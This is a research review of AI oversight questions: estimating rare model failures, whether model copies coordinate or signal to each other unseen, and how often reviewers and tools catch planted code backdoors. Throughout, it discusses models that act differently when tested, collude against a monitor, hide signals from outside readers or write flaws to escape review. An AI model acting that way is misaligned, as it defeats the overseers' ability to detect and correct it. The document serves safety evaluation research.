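3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back into probabilities.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect a straight line in many cases. For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10^−8 for the worst query in 100 and 10^−4 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the line predicts 10^−2 for the worst in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the worst in 100,000. Developers can therefore use a test of 1,000 queries, in which the worst fails once in 10,000 attempts, to predict that the worst of 100,000 queries will fail one time in ten.

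Jones and colleagues calculate the risk of at least one event in N uses as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), with a separate probability for each query.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

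Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed wording of a harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. Jones and colleagues also predicted how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in that case.

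Another approach, called *importance sampling*, makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original was to write it, relative to the copy. An answer that the copy is 1,000 times more likely to write counts as a thousandth of an event. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

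Angell and colleagues also showed that testing one answer per query can miss harmful behaviour that appears over many attempts. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

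Newer methods try to avoid using an altered copy of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. The method uses the model's internal activity to identify these answers.

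Researchers also disagree about how to score such estimates. On a true rate of one in a billion, ordinary squared error barely penalises an estimate of zero, while some scores based on logarithms make the penalty infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the penalty is

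∫ from q to p of (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

Here ε is a tiny number that keeps the penalty finite, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the penalty in the worked example is about the same for an estimate of 1 in 10,000 as for 1 in 1,000,000. At α = 2, the penalty for the lower estimate is nearly five times as large as for the higher one.

The penalty given to underestimates can change which estimation method scores better. Parulekar and Liu compared their own method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps, with an older one that tends to overestimate. Theirs usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but the older one did better when underestimates were penalised much more. A safety team that fears a missed failure more than a false alarm might therefore reasonably choose the older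 method, even though it is usually less accurate.

The tests used models with only one to four layers, and the rare event was a single word or word fragment in response to random input. Even in the roughly 4.3 billion samples used to establish the true rates, a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times. Parulekar and Liu say their method does not certify a model as safe.

### Why deliberate failures are harder to estimate

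Jones and colleagues' forecasts depend on near misses. Accidental failures often produce them, because a request that slightly confuses a model may resemble one that confuses it badly. A model deliberately waiting for a particular situation may produce none. Its elicitation probability could be zero on every test query and close to one when the situation arrives, so the ten highest scores would reflect only its ordinary accidents. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and this assumption fails if the model can tell them apart.

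If a model instead misbehaves at random, in 1 in 100,000 answers whatever the query, sampling 100 answers to each of 100 queries amounts to the same 10,000 tests as before, with the same 90% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

Importance sampling needs an altered copy of the model that misbehaves in the same way as the original, but more often. Angell and colleagues make theirs from examples of harm they already know about, so an unfamiliar kind of covert act could remain rare in the copy too. They also use another model to judge which answers are harmful, and acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could evade detection.

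Deliberate failures may not be independent either. Copies of a model that wait for the same date or news event would all act at once. The long-run failure rate could still be 1 in 100,000, but months of clean use beforehand would be little help in predicting how the copies would behave that day.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that intention could also make a dangerous model easier to identify. A model that hides its aims will occasionally mistake a test for real use. Those mistakes may be too rare to find by sampling, but they should still make the model much more likely to commit a catastrophic act than a harmless model, which would almost never do something so complicated by accident. A rough estimate of that probability might be enough to tell the two apart.

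The centre hopes to get such an estimate from the model's internal workings, without finding an input that triggers the act. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active together, each independently active 1% of the time, the estimate would be 10^−40, far below what sampling could detect. But real features may not be independent, and in the centre's experiments this approach had not yet done better than importance sampling.

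## Experiments on choosing alike without communicating

Copies of a model can act together without exchanging messages only if each independently chooses the same option. Economists have studied how people do this since 1960, and two studies from 2026 tested language models on the same kind of problem.

### A game with too many solutions

In a *pure coordination game*, players choose from the same options without communicating. They win only if their choices match, and every match is worth the same. For example, two players who each pick a whole number from 1 to 100 at random will match 1% of the time.

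Game theorists usually predict behaviour by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. This method can't predict which number the players will name here, because all 100 matching pairs are equilibria. If both players name 37, for example, neither gains by switching to another number.

People nevertheless do much better than chance. The best-known examples are puzzles that the economist Thomas Schelling tried on an informal sample of respondents and described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). When he asked them to call heads or tails and try to match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. He also asked where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not arranged a place, and a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he asked them to choose a time as well, nearly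 all chose noon.

Heads has no advantage over tails except that people usually say it first. Grand Central probably stood out because the respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there arrive at that station. Tourists from Japan might have chosen the Statue of Liberty. A focal point works because of what the players have in common, so an outsider may not be able to guess it.

Schelling had no comparison group, so he couldn't tell how many of the 36 people said heads because they wanted to match and how many would have said it anyway. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) separated the two by giving the same questions to one group that simply answered and another that tried to match an unknown partner. Asked to name a flower, about a third of the first group wrote "rose", compared with about two thirds of the second. The most popular colour was blue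 in the first group but red in the second, so people who want to match don't just give their own favourite.

### Measuring agreement

To compare groups, researchers use the *coordination index*, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from the group chose the same option. If n players choose among m options, and m₁ of them choose option 1, m₂ choose option 2 and so on, then

coordination index = [ m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + … ] / [ n(n − 1) ]

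The numerator is the number of ordered pairs of players who match, and the denominator is the total number of ordered pairs. Suppose ten players choose among four options, which get 7, 2, 1 and 0 votes. The numerator is 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 0 + 0 = 44, and the denominator is 10 × 9 = 90. The index is 44/90, or about 0.49, so two of these players drawn at random have a roughly even chance of matching.

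Matching is easier with fewer options, so researchers also multiply the index by the number of options. This gives the *normalised coordination index*, which is 4 × 0.49, or about 1.96, in the example. Random choice scores about 1 however many options there are. The maximum is the number of options, so a perfect score in the example is 4. Schelling's heads-or-tails answers have an index of 0.75 and a normalised index of 1.50, out of a maximum of 2.

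### Two accounts of why focal points work

One explanation is *cognitive hierarchy theory*, in which players reason about each other at different levels. A player at the lowest level chooses whatever comes to mind. A player one level up expects a lowest-level partner, so she chooses what she thinks most people would pick without reflection. A player at the next level expects a partner who reasons this way, and in a matching game he makes the same choice. Choices at every level therefore depend on what players at the lowest level find attractive.

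The other explanation is *team reasoning*. A team reasoner starts by asking what she and her partner should do together, rather than what her partner is likely to do. She looks for a rule that would make their choices match if both followed it, and then follows it herself. The rule may lead to an option that hardly anyone would choose on impulse.

For example, one question in the experiments lists Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. A player who guesses what others would like might choose Florida, because many people go there on holiday. A team reasoner might choose Ontario, because the rule "take the one that isn't in the United States" leads to a single answer.

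Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two theories with experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Around 50 participants answered multiple-choice questions (14 in each city) under one of three instructions. Those told to "pick" simply chose an answer, those told to "guess" tried to predict a random partner's choice, and those told to "coordinate" tried to choose the same answer as a partner who was trying to do the same.

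The theories make different predictions about the "guess" and "coordinate" instructions. If people coordinate by anticipating what others would pick, both instructions should produce much the same answers. If they use team reasoning, the answers can differ, and players may match more often when told to coordinate. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the average normalised scores for people. In Amsterdam they scored 1.12 when picking, 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating. In Nottingham they scored 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18, so most of the improvement came between picking and guessing.

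These results fit the conclusion of Bardsley and colleagues that the Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. When Aharon and colleagues sorted the answers by type, they found that people in Amsterdam who were trying to coordinate moved towards the only option that lacked some property the others shared, as Ontario does. In Nottingham, most people who were guessing or coordinating chose Florida.

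Later work has mostly studied when people use each kind of reasoning. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, used games with three equilibria, one of which was always best for the team. Players were more likely to reason as a team if that outcome also gave them more equal payoffs than the alternatives. They were less likely to do so if another outcome would have left both better off.

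*Focal Points Revisited* (2017) notes that much of the data might have a simpler explanation, which is that players give the best reply to a partner choosing at random. If matching on one option pays £10 and matching on another pays £9, such a player chooses the £10 option. But this can't explain why people choose heads, since heads and tails are equally good against a random partner.

Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining strategic coordination*, list social projection as another possible explanation, in which players assume that others will choose as they do. People are often wrong to assume this, but a model playing with a copy of itself would usually be right, and could match its partner without reasoning about which option stands out.

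Copies of a model may choose alike because they share first impulses or because they follow the same rule, and an evaluator who wants to predict their choice needs to know which. If they rely on shared first impulses, she can find the answer they would settle on by asking the model the question without mentioning a partner. If they rely on a rule, that answer may appear only when the model is trying to match a partner.

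### Language models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues gave the 28 questions to more than 20 models, with the same three instructions, and told the models that their partner was another language model. They ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and two sizes of GPT-oss from OpenAI.

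When the task was simply to pick an answer, the pooled answers of all seven models agreed more than people's did. The models' lead shrank when the task was to "guess" or "coordinate". They still kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

Models from the same family agree with each other more. The table gives the average normalised index for people and for two of the families, with answers pooled within each family.

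| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from one family appear to do about as well as people at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham, and a mixture of families appears to do worse. Aharon and colleagues write that people stayed ahead on both even when all the models came from one family. But in their own averages, Llama scored higher than people on both, and Qwen was behind only on coordinating, by very little.

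The averages don't show how badly the models did on some questions. When the options were win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing and win a trophy, people overwhelmingly chose the money and scored 4.33 out of 5, meaning two of them would match 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, or 54%. On a question about times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On the question with Florida and Ontario, the models tended to choose whichever option was listed first, which often led to a mismatch because the order changed between runs.

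Models made some of their choices for reasons that few people would share. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. People trying to guess their partner's choice mostly chose 2000.

Aharon and colleagues ran the GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more effort did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes reduced it. The larger model often wrote an elaborate analysis and then chose the first option in the shuffled list anyway. When they told it to think like someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978 at high effort, because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. This reasoning is clever, but it helps the models coordinate only if the partner thinks of it too.

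The instruction to consider local culture raised the average scores, to as much as 3.00 for Qwen on guessing in Amsterdam. On the question about times of the week, the models scored 4.74 when coordinating, because they now nearly always chose Saturday night. But the instruction also told the models that their partner was a person from the city, so it changed the task as well as giving a hint. The instruction made no difference on the Florida question. The models did better on that question when Aharon and colleagues recommended choosing the option most different from the others, which led the models to choose Ontario almost every time.

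Models and people often settle on different answers. When Aharon and colleagues mixed human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B, the normalised coordination index was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam than for people alone, and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. An overseer who guesses what copies of a model would agree on may therefore be wrong. Asking the model would be more reliable. A focal point involves no secret key, so anyone who can run the model can ask it the same question many times and see which answer it gives most often.

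Aharon and colleagues also tested the models on a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players sit at different places on a nine-by-nine board with discs of various values. Each player privately decides who should get each disc. If they choose the same player, that player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. An obvious way to avoid disputes is to give each disc to the nearer player.

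GPT-oss-120B played much like a program that always follows this rule. When a model was paired with choices students had made earlier, the pair scored about 61 in total, compared with 66 when the program replaced the model and 51 for two students. Longer reasoning again brought no consistent gain, but model size made a large difference. The human side averaged 32.0 points when paired with GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss-20B.

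### How much of the agreement is coordination

Llama models agree a good deal even without being told to match. When told only to "pick", they score 2.02 and 2.21, about as high as people who try hard to match. People given the same instruction score 1.12 and 1.20, close to chance, because their tastes differ.

The models gain little by trying to match. Between "pick" and "coordinate", people improved by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while Llama models improved by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen models by 0.15 both times. On the question about winning money or chocolate, the models scored slightly lower when trying to match (2.71) than when just picking (2.80).

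Aharon and colleagues attribute the higher scores within a family to less varied output. In the simplest case, a model always gives its most likely answer. Two copies with identical prompts would then match on every question and score perfectly, even if neither could work out what a partner would choose.

The order of the options can also raise the scores. Suppose a model always takes the first option on a five-option question, and the three orders begin with three different options. Each of those options gets 30 of the 90 answers, so the index is 3 × 30 × 29 / (90 × 89), or 0.33, and the normalised index is 1.63. If two of the three orders begin with the same option, the normalised index is 2.75. The model's score is well above 1 and might be higher than the human average, even though its choices don't depend on which option stands out. Using ten or twenty different orders would have greatly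 reduced this problem.

Why copies agree doesn't always matter. If a model and a monitor built from it both miss the same bug, the bug gets through whether or not they coordinated. But agreement that comes from identical prompts is easily lost, because copies at work rarely see the same text. One may be fixing a payment system while another summarises a contract, and their most likely answers to the same question could differ. A good test of deliberate coordination would therefore give each copy different surrounding text and check whether their answers match more often under "coordinate" than under "pick".

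### Signalling to a copy without an agreed code

Leaving a message for another copy of the same model, without having agreed how to write it, is an easier task than choosing alike in silence. The mathematics of hidden messages doesn't establish whether separate copies would settle on the same convention. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested something close to this with seven models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

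In one experiment, a copy of a model, the sender, received two words and was told which was the target. It wrote a description of each word. A separate copy, the receiver, was shown only the words and the descriptions, and had to name the target. Both copies received the rules, but they shared no memory and could not discuss a method beforehand. The experiment used 300 pairs of words, of which 100 were near-synonyms such as "creator" and "maker", 100 were abstract and 100 were concrete.

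Shirnin and Kudelya tested each pair of words twice, keeping the words in the same order but switching the target from one to the other. They counted the pair as a success only if the receiver was right both times.

They counted a pair as correct only if the receiver was right in both rounds, because a receiver can be right for the wrong reason. One that always chooses the first word, or always prefers "hotel" to "vessel", will be right in one round and wrong in the other. It would score 50% if each round counted separately, but it scores 0% when both must be right. A receiver that guesses at random is right half the time in each round, so it scores 25%.

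A receiver with a weaker preference for one word scores in between. If it ignores the descriptions and chooses that word with probability q, it succeeds in both rounds with probability q(1 − q), which is 16% when q is 0.8 and never more than 25%. A score well above 25% therefore shows that the receiver is getting information from the descriptions.

With no restrictions on what the sender could write, all seven models scored far above that level.

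| Model | Pairs correct in both rounds |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.7% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.0% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because senders often just wrote that one of the words was the target, which any reader could understand without a shared convention. More surprisingly, two models still failed on a fifth to a third of the pairs when they were free to do this. The type of word made little difference, except that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did worse on near-synonyms.

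When Shirnin and Kudelya told senders to avoid signals that an outside reader would notice, most models' scores dropped sharply, but one model's score stayed above 90%.

Another experiment paired senders and receivers from different families under the same restriction, using three models and 30 pairs of words. The six combinations scored between 40% and 83%, averaging 62%. The highest score came from Gemini 3.1 Pro reading descriptions by GPT-oss-120B, and the lowest from GPT-oss-120B reading descriptions by Qwen 3.6 Plus. These results suggest that only some of the conventions carry over between families. This supports METR's advice to use several different models for important reviews, but a monitor from another family might still be able to read the signals and respond to them.

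The size of the drop is uncertain. Shirnin and Kudelya used only pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies, so the 100% score within each model results from that selection. If they had rerun the same models on those pairs, some of those scores might also have fallen. The sample is also small, since a score of 40% is 12 pairs out of 30, and random guessing would average seven or eight.

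### From matching answers to acting together

Agreement is easier in these experiments than it would be for colluding copies of a model. The players know that they have a partner, that the partner wants to match them and that both are answering the same question. In the matching games they also have a short list of options. A copy of a model at work would have to infer all of this, starting with whether other copies had the same aim and were looking for the same opportunity. Shirnin and Kudelya warn that their results do not show that similar behaviour would emerge in ordinary use, where nobody has told the models to coordinate.

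To act jointly, copies would also have to match on several choices, including what to do, when to do it and perhaps which system to target. The Llama average for coordinating in Nottingham was a normalised index of 2.50, which on a five-option question means that two answers match half the time. If a plan needed three independent matches at that rate, two copies would get all three right in one attempt out of eight. At the 87% match rate that people reached on the question about money, the copies would succeed about 65% of the time.

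Choosing alike is even harder with more copies. If each copy independently chooses the most popular option 70% of the time, two copies will both choose it 49% of the time, but ten copies will all choose it less than 3% of the time. For ten copies to have a 60% chance of all choosing it, each would have to choose it about 95% of the time. Low variety in a model's output could help its copies choose alike, if they see similar enough situations.

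Timing is probably the hardest part. Nearly all of Schelling's respondents chose noon, so a time can be a focal point, and a date or a news event could serve the same purpose for models. But Schelling's respondents knew which day they were meeting. A copy that starts work when a user opens a conversation may not know the time, and it may no longer be running at the chosen time. Neither of the 2026 studies included a question about when to act.

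A player who guesses wrong in these games only misses the prize, except in the disc game, where a dispute carries a penalty of a fifth of a disc's value. A copy of an AI model that acted alone could be caught, and its developer might then look for the same behaviour in all the other copies. So before acting, a cautious copy would need to be much more confident that the others would do the same than a player needs to be when naming a flower.

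Some plans require less coordination. A model monitored by a copy of itself needs only that copy to cooperate, and the two don't need to agree on a time because the monitor can respond when it sees the work. If any one of a thousand copies could do serious damage alone, the copies would not have to agree on anything. Agents that can message each other openly, as many can, do not need a focal point. The 2026 experiments are most relevant to monitoring by copies, since the receiver in *For Your Eyes Only*, like such a monitor, reads text from another copy. But that receiver had instructions to look for the sender's signal and act on it, whereas a monitor has instructions to report anything suspicious. Neither study measured whether a monitor would disregard its instructions to help a copy of itself.

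## How often reviewers find planted flaws in code

A model that plants a flaw in code succeeds only if the reviewer misses it. Researchers have measured how often people notice security flaws in code review and, more recently, how often models and automated tools find planted ones.

### Backdoors and ordinary bugs

A *backdoor* is a deliberately built, hidden way into a system. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* defines it as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to privileged functions or information. The paper divides a backdoor into four parts, which can be seen in a login page that lets in anyone who types a secret password. The password field is the input source, the check for the secret password is the trigger, the code that skips the normal checks is the payload, and access to someone else's account is the privileged state.

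An accidental bug can give an attacker the same access as a deliberate backdoor. The difference is intent, which Thomas and Francillon define by comparing how the system really works with how its developer understands it and how its users expect it to work. The developer knows about a backdoor but users don't expect it, whereas an accidental vulnerability is unknown to the developer and unexpected by users. An analyst can examine the program but has to infer what the developer understood, for example from the record of who changed the code and when. Many real cases are ambiguous enough that the developer can deny responsibility.

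A reviewer can fix a flaw without knowing whether it was deliberate. But whoever supervises the AI model needs to know, because if the reviewer mistakes a planted flaw for carelessness, the model can still plant another.

### What people find in code review

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's change before it becomes part of the program. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an online experiment with 146 participants, most of them with at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers had put a security flaw in the change but did not mention security beforehand.

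Eighty participants received a code change with a textbook SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker send commands to a database through an input field. Of these, 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 participants received a change with a less familiar flaw that had the same root cause. The program accepted negative numbers where it shouldn't have, which a user could exploit, and 14 participants (21%) noticed.

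The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and asked those who had missed it to look again. Of the remaining 28 participants, 13 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the less familiar flaw. In all, 60 participants (41%) never found the flaw they had been given. Some of those who missed the less familiar one said they had found an unrelated bug and assumed it was the vulnerability.

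Some of the second-round finds may have come just from looking twice, since no group looked again without the warning. A follow-up study, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 developers to different instructions before they started. The code contained two flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated method of protecting stored passwords.

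| Instructions | Found the revealing error message | Found the outdated password protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security faults | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Telling developers to look for security faults raised detection from 3% to 46% for one flaw and from 21% to 61% for the other. Across both flaws, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%. The paper's headline figure, that these developers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, is a ratio of odds rather than of detection rates. The checklists made no significant difference, even though both included items that pointed to the two flaws.

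Many of the developers who had no security instructions said they had been concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code. One who missed the outdated password protection explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." A company can easily tell its reviewers to look for security faults, but these experiments measured a single short review, so they don't show whether reviewers would stay as alert after reading hundreds of clean changes from a model.

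Reviewers miss flaws even when checking security is their only task. In a study published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report possible problems.

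Adding reviewers should catch more flaws. If each has a 46% chance of finding a given flaw and their chances are independent, at least one of three will find it 84% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers with similar training tend to know the same textbook flaws, and a flaw that the first reviewer doesn't recognise may well get past the other two.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

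The best-known recent backdoor was in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool that many Linux systems include. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name "Jia Tan" worked on the project for over two years as a diligent and effective contributor. The project eventually let Jia Tan change the code directly and made them a maintainer, one of the people responsible for it. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

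After the discovery, Lasse Collin, the project's other maintainer, confirmed in *XZ Utils backdoor* (2024) that two releases contained the backdoor and that Jia Tan had created and signed both. The signatures were genuine, but they only proved who had made the releases.

Andres Freund, a developer, discovered the backdoor outside the project's review process. *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024) reports that he was measuring performance when he noticed that failed logins over SSH, a standard way to connect to remote computers, were using a lot of processor time. He traced the delay to XZ Utils.

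By the time of the attack, Jia Tan was one of the people others relied on to check the code. He had earned that position through two years of good work, but that record was poor evidence of what he would do once he had it. An AI model with a long record of useful changes could gain similar trust, and its reviewers might reasonably start to read its work less closely. The case also supports monitoring software in use, because the program's behavior while running revealed what review had missed.

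Known cases show that reviewers can find backdoors but not how often they do, because nobody can count the backdoors that remain undiscovered. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, write that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. Thomas and Francillon observe that documented backdoors are generally simple. This may be because most attackers use simple methods or because people mostly find the simple ones. To measure a detection rate, researchers have to plant backdoors themselves.

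### Models and tools that look for backdoors

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, added backdoors to open-source server software for a benchmark called BinaryAudit. They then compiled the software, turning its readable source code into instructions for the processor. The models received only the compiled programs and some free analysis tools. In most tasks, the models had to report that there was a backdoor and identify the function that contained it.

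Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37%. On clean programs, the models reported non-existent backdoors or other problems 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues did not try hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled human analyst could find them fairly easily, but they give no human scores.

Some of the errors resemble those of human reviewers. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it could run commands on the computer. It assumed this was a normal feature of the program and did not check where the commands came from, so it missed that an outside user supplied them. On another program, Gemini 3 Pro described in detail a backdoor that did not exist.

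A later set of results, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models and 33 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex at its "xhigh" reasoning setting found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 49% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. Without the "xhigh" setting, GPT-5.2-Codex is listed at only 9%. The elicitation problem therefore applies to reviewers too, since a developer who tested a monitor at the wrong setting could badly underestimate it.

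The best score on the benchmark rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. Newer models have come out since, so these detection rates are probably out of date. Newer models don't always score higher, though. GPT-5.4 found only 18% of the planted flaws at the "xhigh" setting, well below the older GPT-5.2-Codex at the same setting.

The false-alarm rates are even less certain, because they depend on only a few clean programs. Two of these were versions of Sozu, a program that distributes web traffic between servers. The models correctly passed one in 97% of runs (Quesma, *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative*) but the other in only 82% (Quesma, *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*). Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5 were right every time on the first and wrong every time on the second. Even if all 33 tasks in the benchmark had been different clean programs,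 a perfect score would show only that the false-alarm rate was below about 9%, by the rule of three.

Conventional software can do better when it has more information. Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, an automated testing tool that compares how the old and new versions of a program behave. They tested it on 13 popular open-source projects, with 20 ten-minute trials for each version. For individual changes, it detected backdoors 90% of the time, based on only 13 changes with backdoors, and raised false alarms 0.2% of the time, based on 432 safe changes. For full releases, which combine many changes, the figures were 83% and 4.3%. Because Lily had the source code and an earlier version to compare against, its scores don't show that it would beat the models at their own task.

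### Why false alarms matter when planted flaws are rare

If planted flaws are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Let b be the share of programs that contain a backdoor, d the monitor's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are real = b·d / [ b·d + (1 − b)·f ]

Suppose a company checks 100,000 programs, of which 100 contain a backdoor, using a monitor with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's detection rate of 49% and false-alarm rate of 17%. The monitor flags 49 of the backdoors and misses 51. It also flags 16,983 clean programs, so fewer than 3 alarms in 1,000 are real. If a person takes half an hour to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 8,500 hours, which is more than four years of full-time work for one reviewer.

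The next table gives the share of alarms that would be real for several monitors. The last row is a hypothetical monitor with Gemini's detection rate but a lower false alarm rate of 0.001%. Grabowski and colleagues say practical software for detecting malicious code should stay below that rate.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms if 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor | Real alarms if 1 in 100,000 has one |
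|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compiled programs | 49% | 17% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| Lily, full releases | 83% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| Lily, individual changes | 90% | 0.2% | 31% | 0.4% |
| Hypothetical monitor | 49% | 0.001% | 98% | 33% |

This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so many backdoors. Half of the releases in Lily's test had one, and at that rate about 95% of the tool's alarms would be real. If only 1 release in 1,000 had a backdoor, that share would fall to 1.9% with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

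When planted flaws are rare, a slightly lower detection rate can be worth accepting to avoid false alarms. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors, three percentage points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it would be a much better monitor if its false-alarm rate is close to zero. Confirming a rate below 0.001% would require testing about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm, by the rule of three.

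False alarms may also make human reviewers less effective. Someone who has dismissed 300 alarms in a row will probably expect the next one to be false too, and the experiments on security instructions suggest that reviewers' expectations affect what they notice. An alarm that points to a specific place in the code is quicker to check. Kokkonis and colleagues report that Lily left people fewer than a dozen lines to inspect, even when a release had changed thousands or millions.

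Concentrating on the riskiest cases helps here, as it does with tests for rare misbehaviour. If 1 in 100 changes to sensitive code has a backdoor, instead of 1 in 1,000, the share of Lily's alarms that are real rises from 31% to 82%.

Judging whether a flaw was planted poses a further base-rate problem. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 code review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 changes with vulnerabilities, or about 1 in 650. Suppose a model makes accidental mistakes at that rate and also plants a flaw in 1 change in 100,000. A reviewer who found every flaw would find about 155 accidental ones for each planted one. If the planted flaws looked accidental too, she would have little reason to suspect the model.

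### Flaws written to escape review

The human studies may overstate how well reviewers would find flaws that a capable model wrote to get past them. Braz and colleagues planted undisguised flaws of types that developers commonly introduce by accident, and wanted participants to be able to spot them from the code on the screen. Even so, detection dropped from 65% to 21% when the flaw lacked a familiar pattern. A model trying to avoid detection could choose the less familiar kind and test its work against a copy of the reviewer.

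There are also reasons to think real reviewers would do better. Participants in these experiments read unfamiliar code in an online exercise, and their reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. A team that knows its own program may notice that a change has no good reason to be there, and it also has automated tests and other reviewers. A backdoor must also work when its author needs it, which can leave traces that an accidental bug does not. For example, the XZ Utils backdoor slowed down logins, which led one curious developer to find it.

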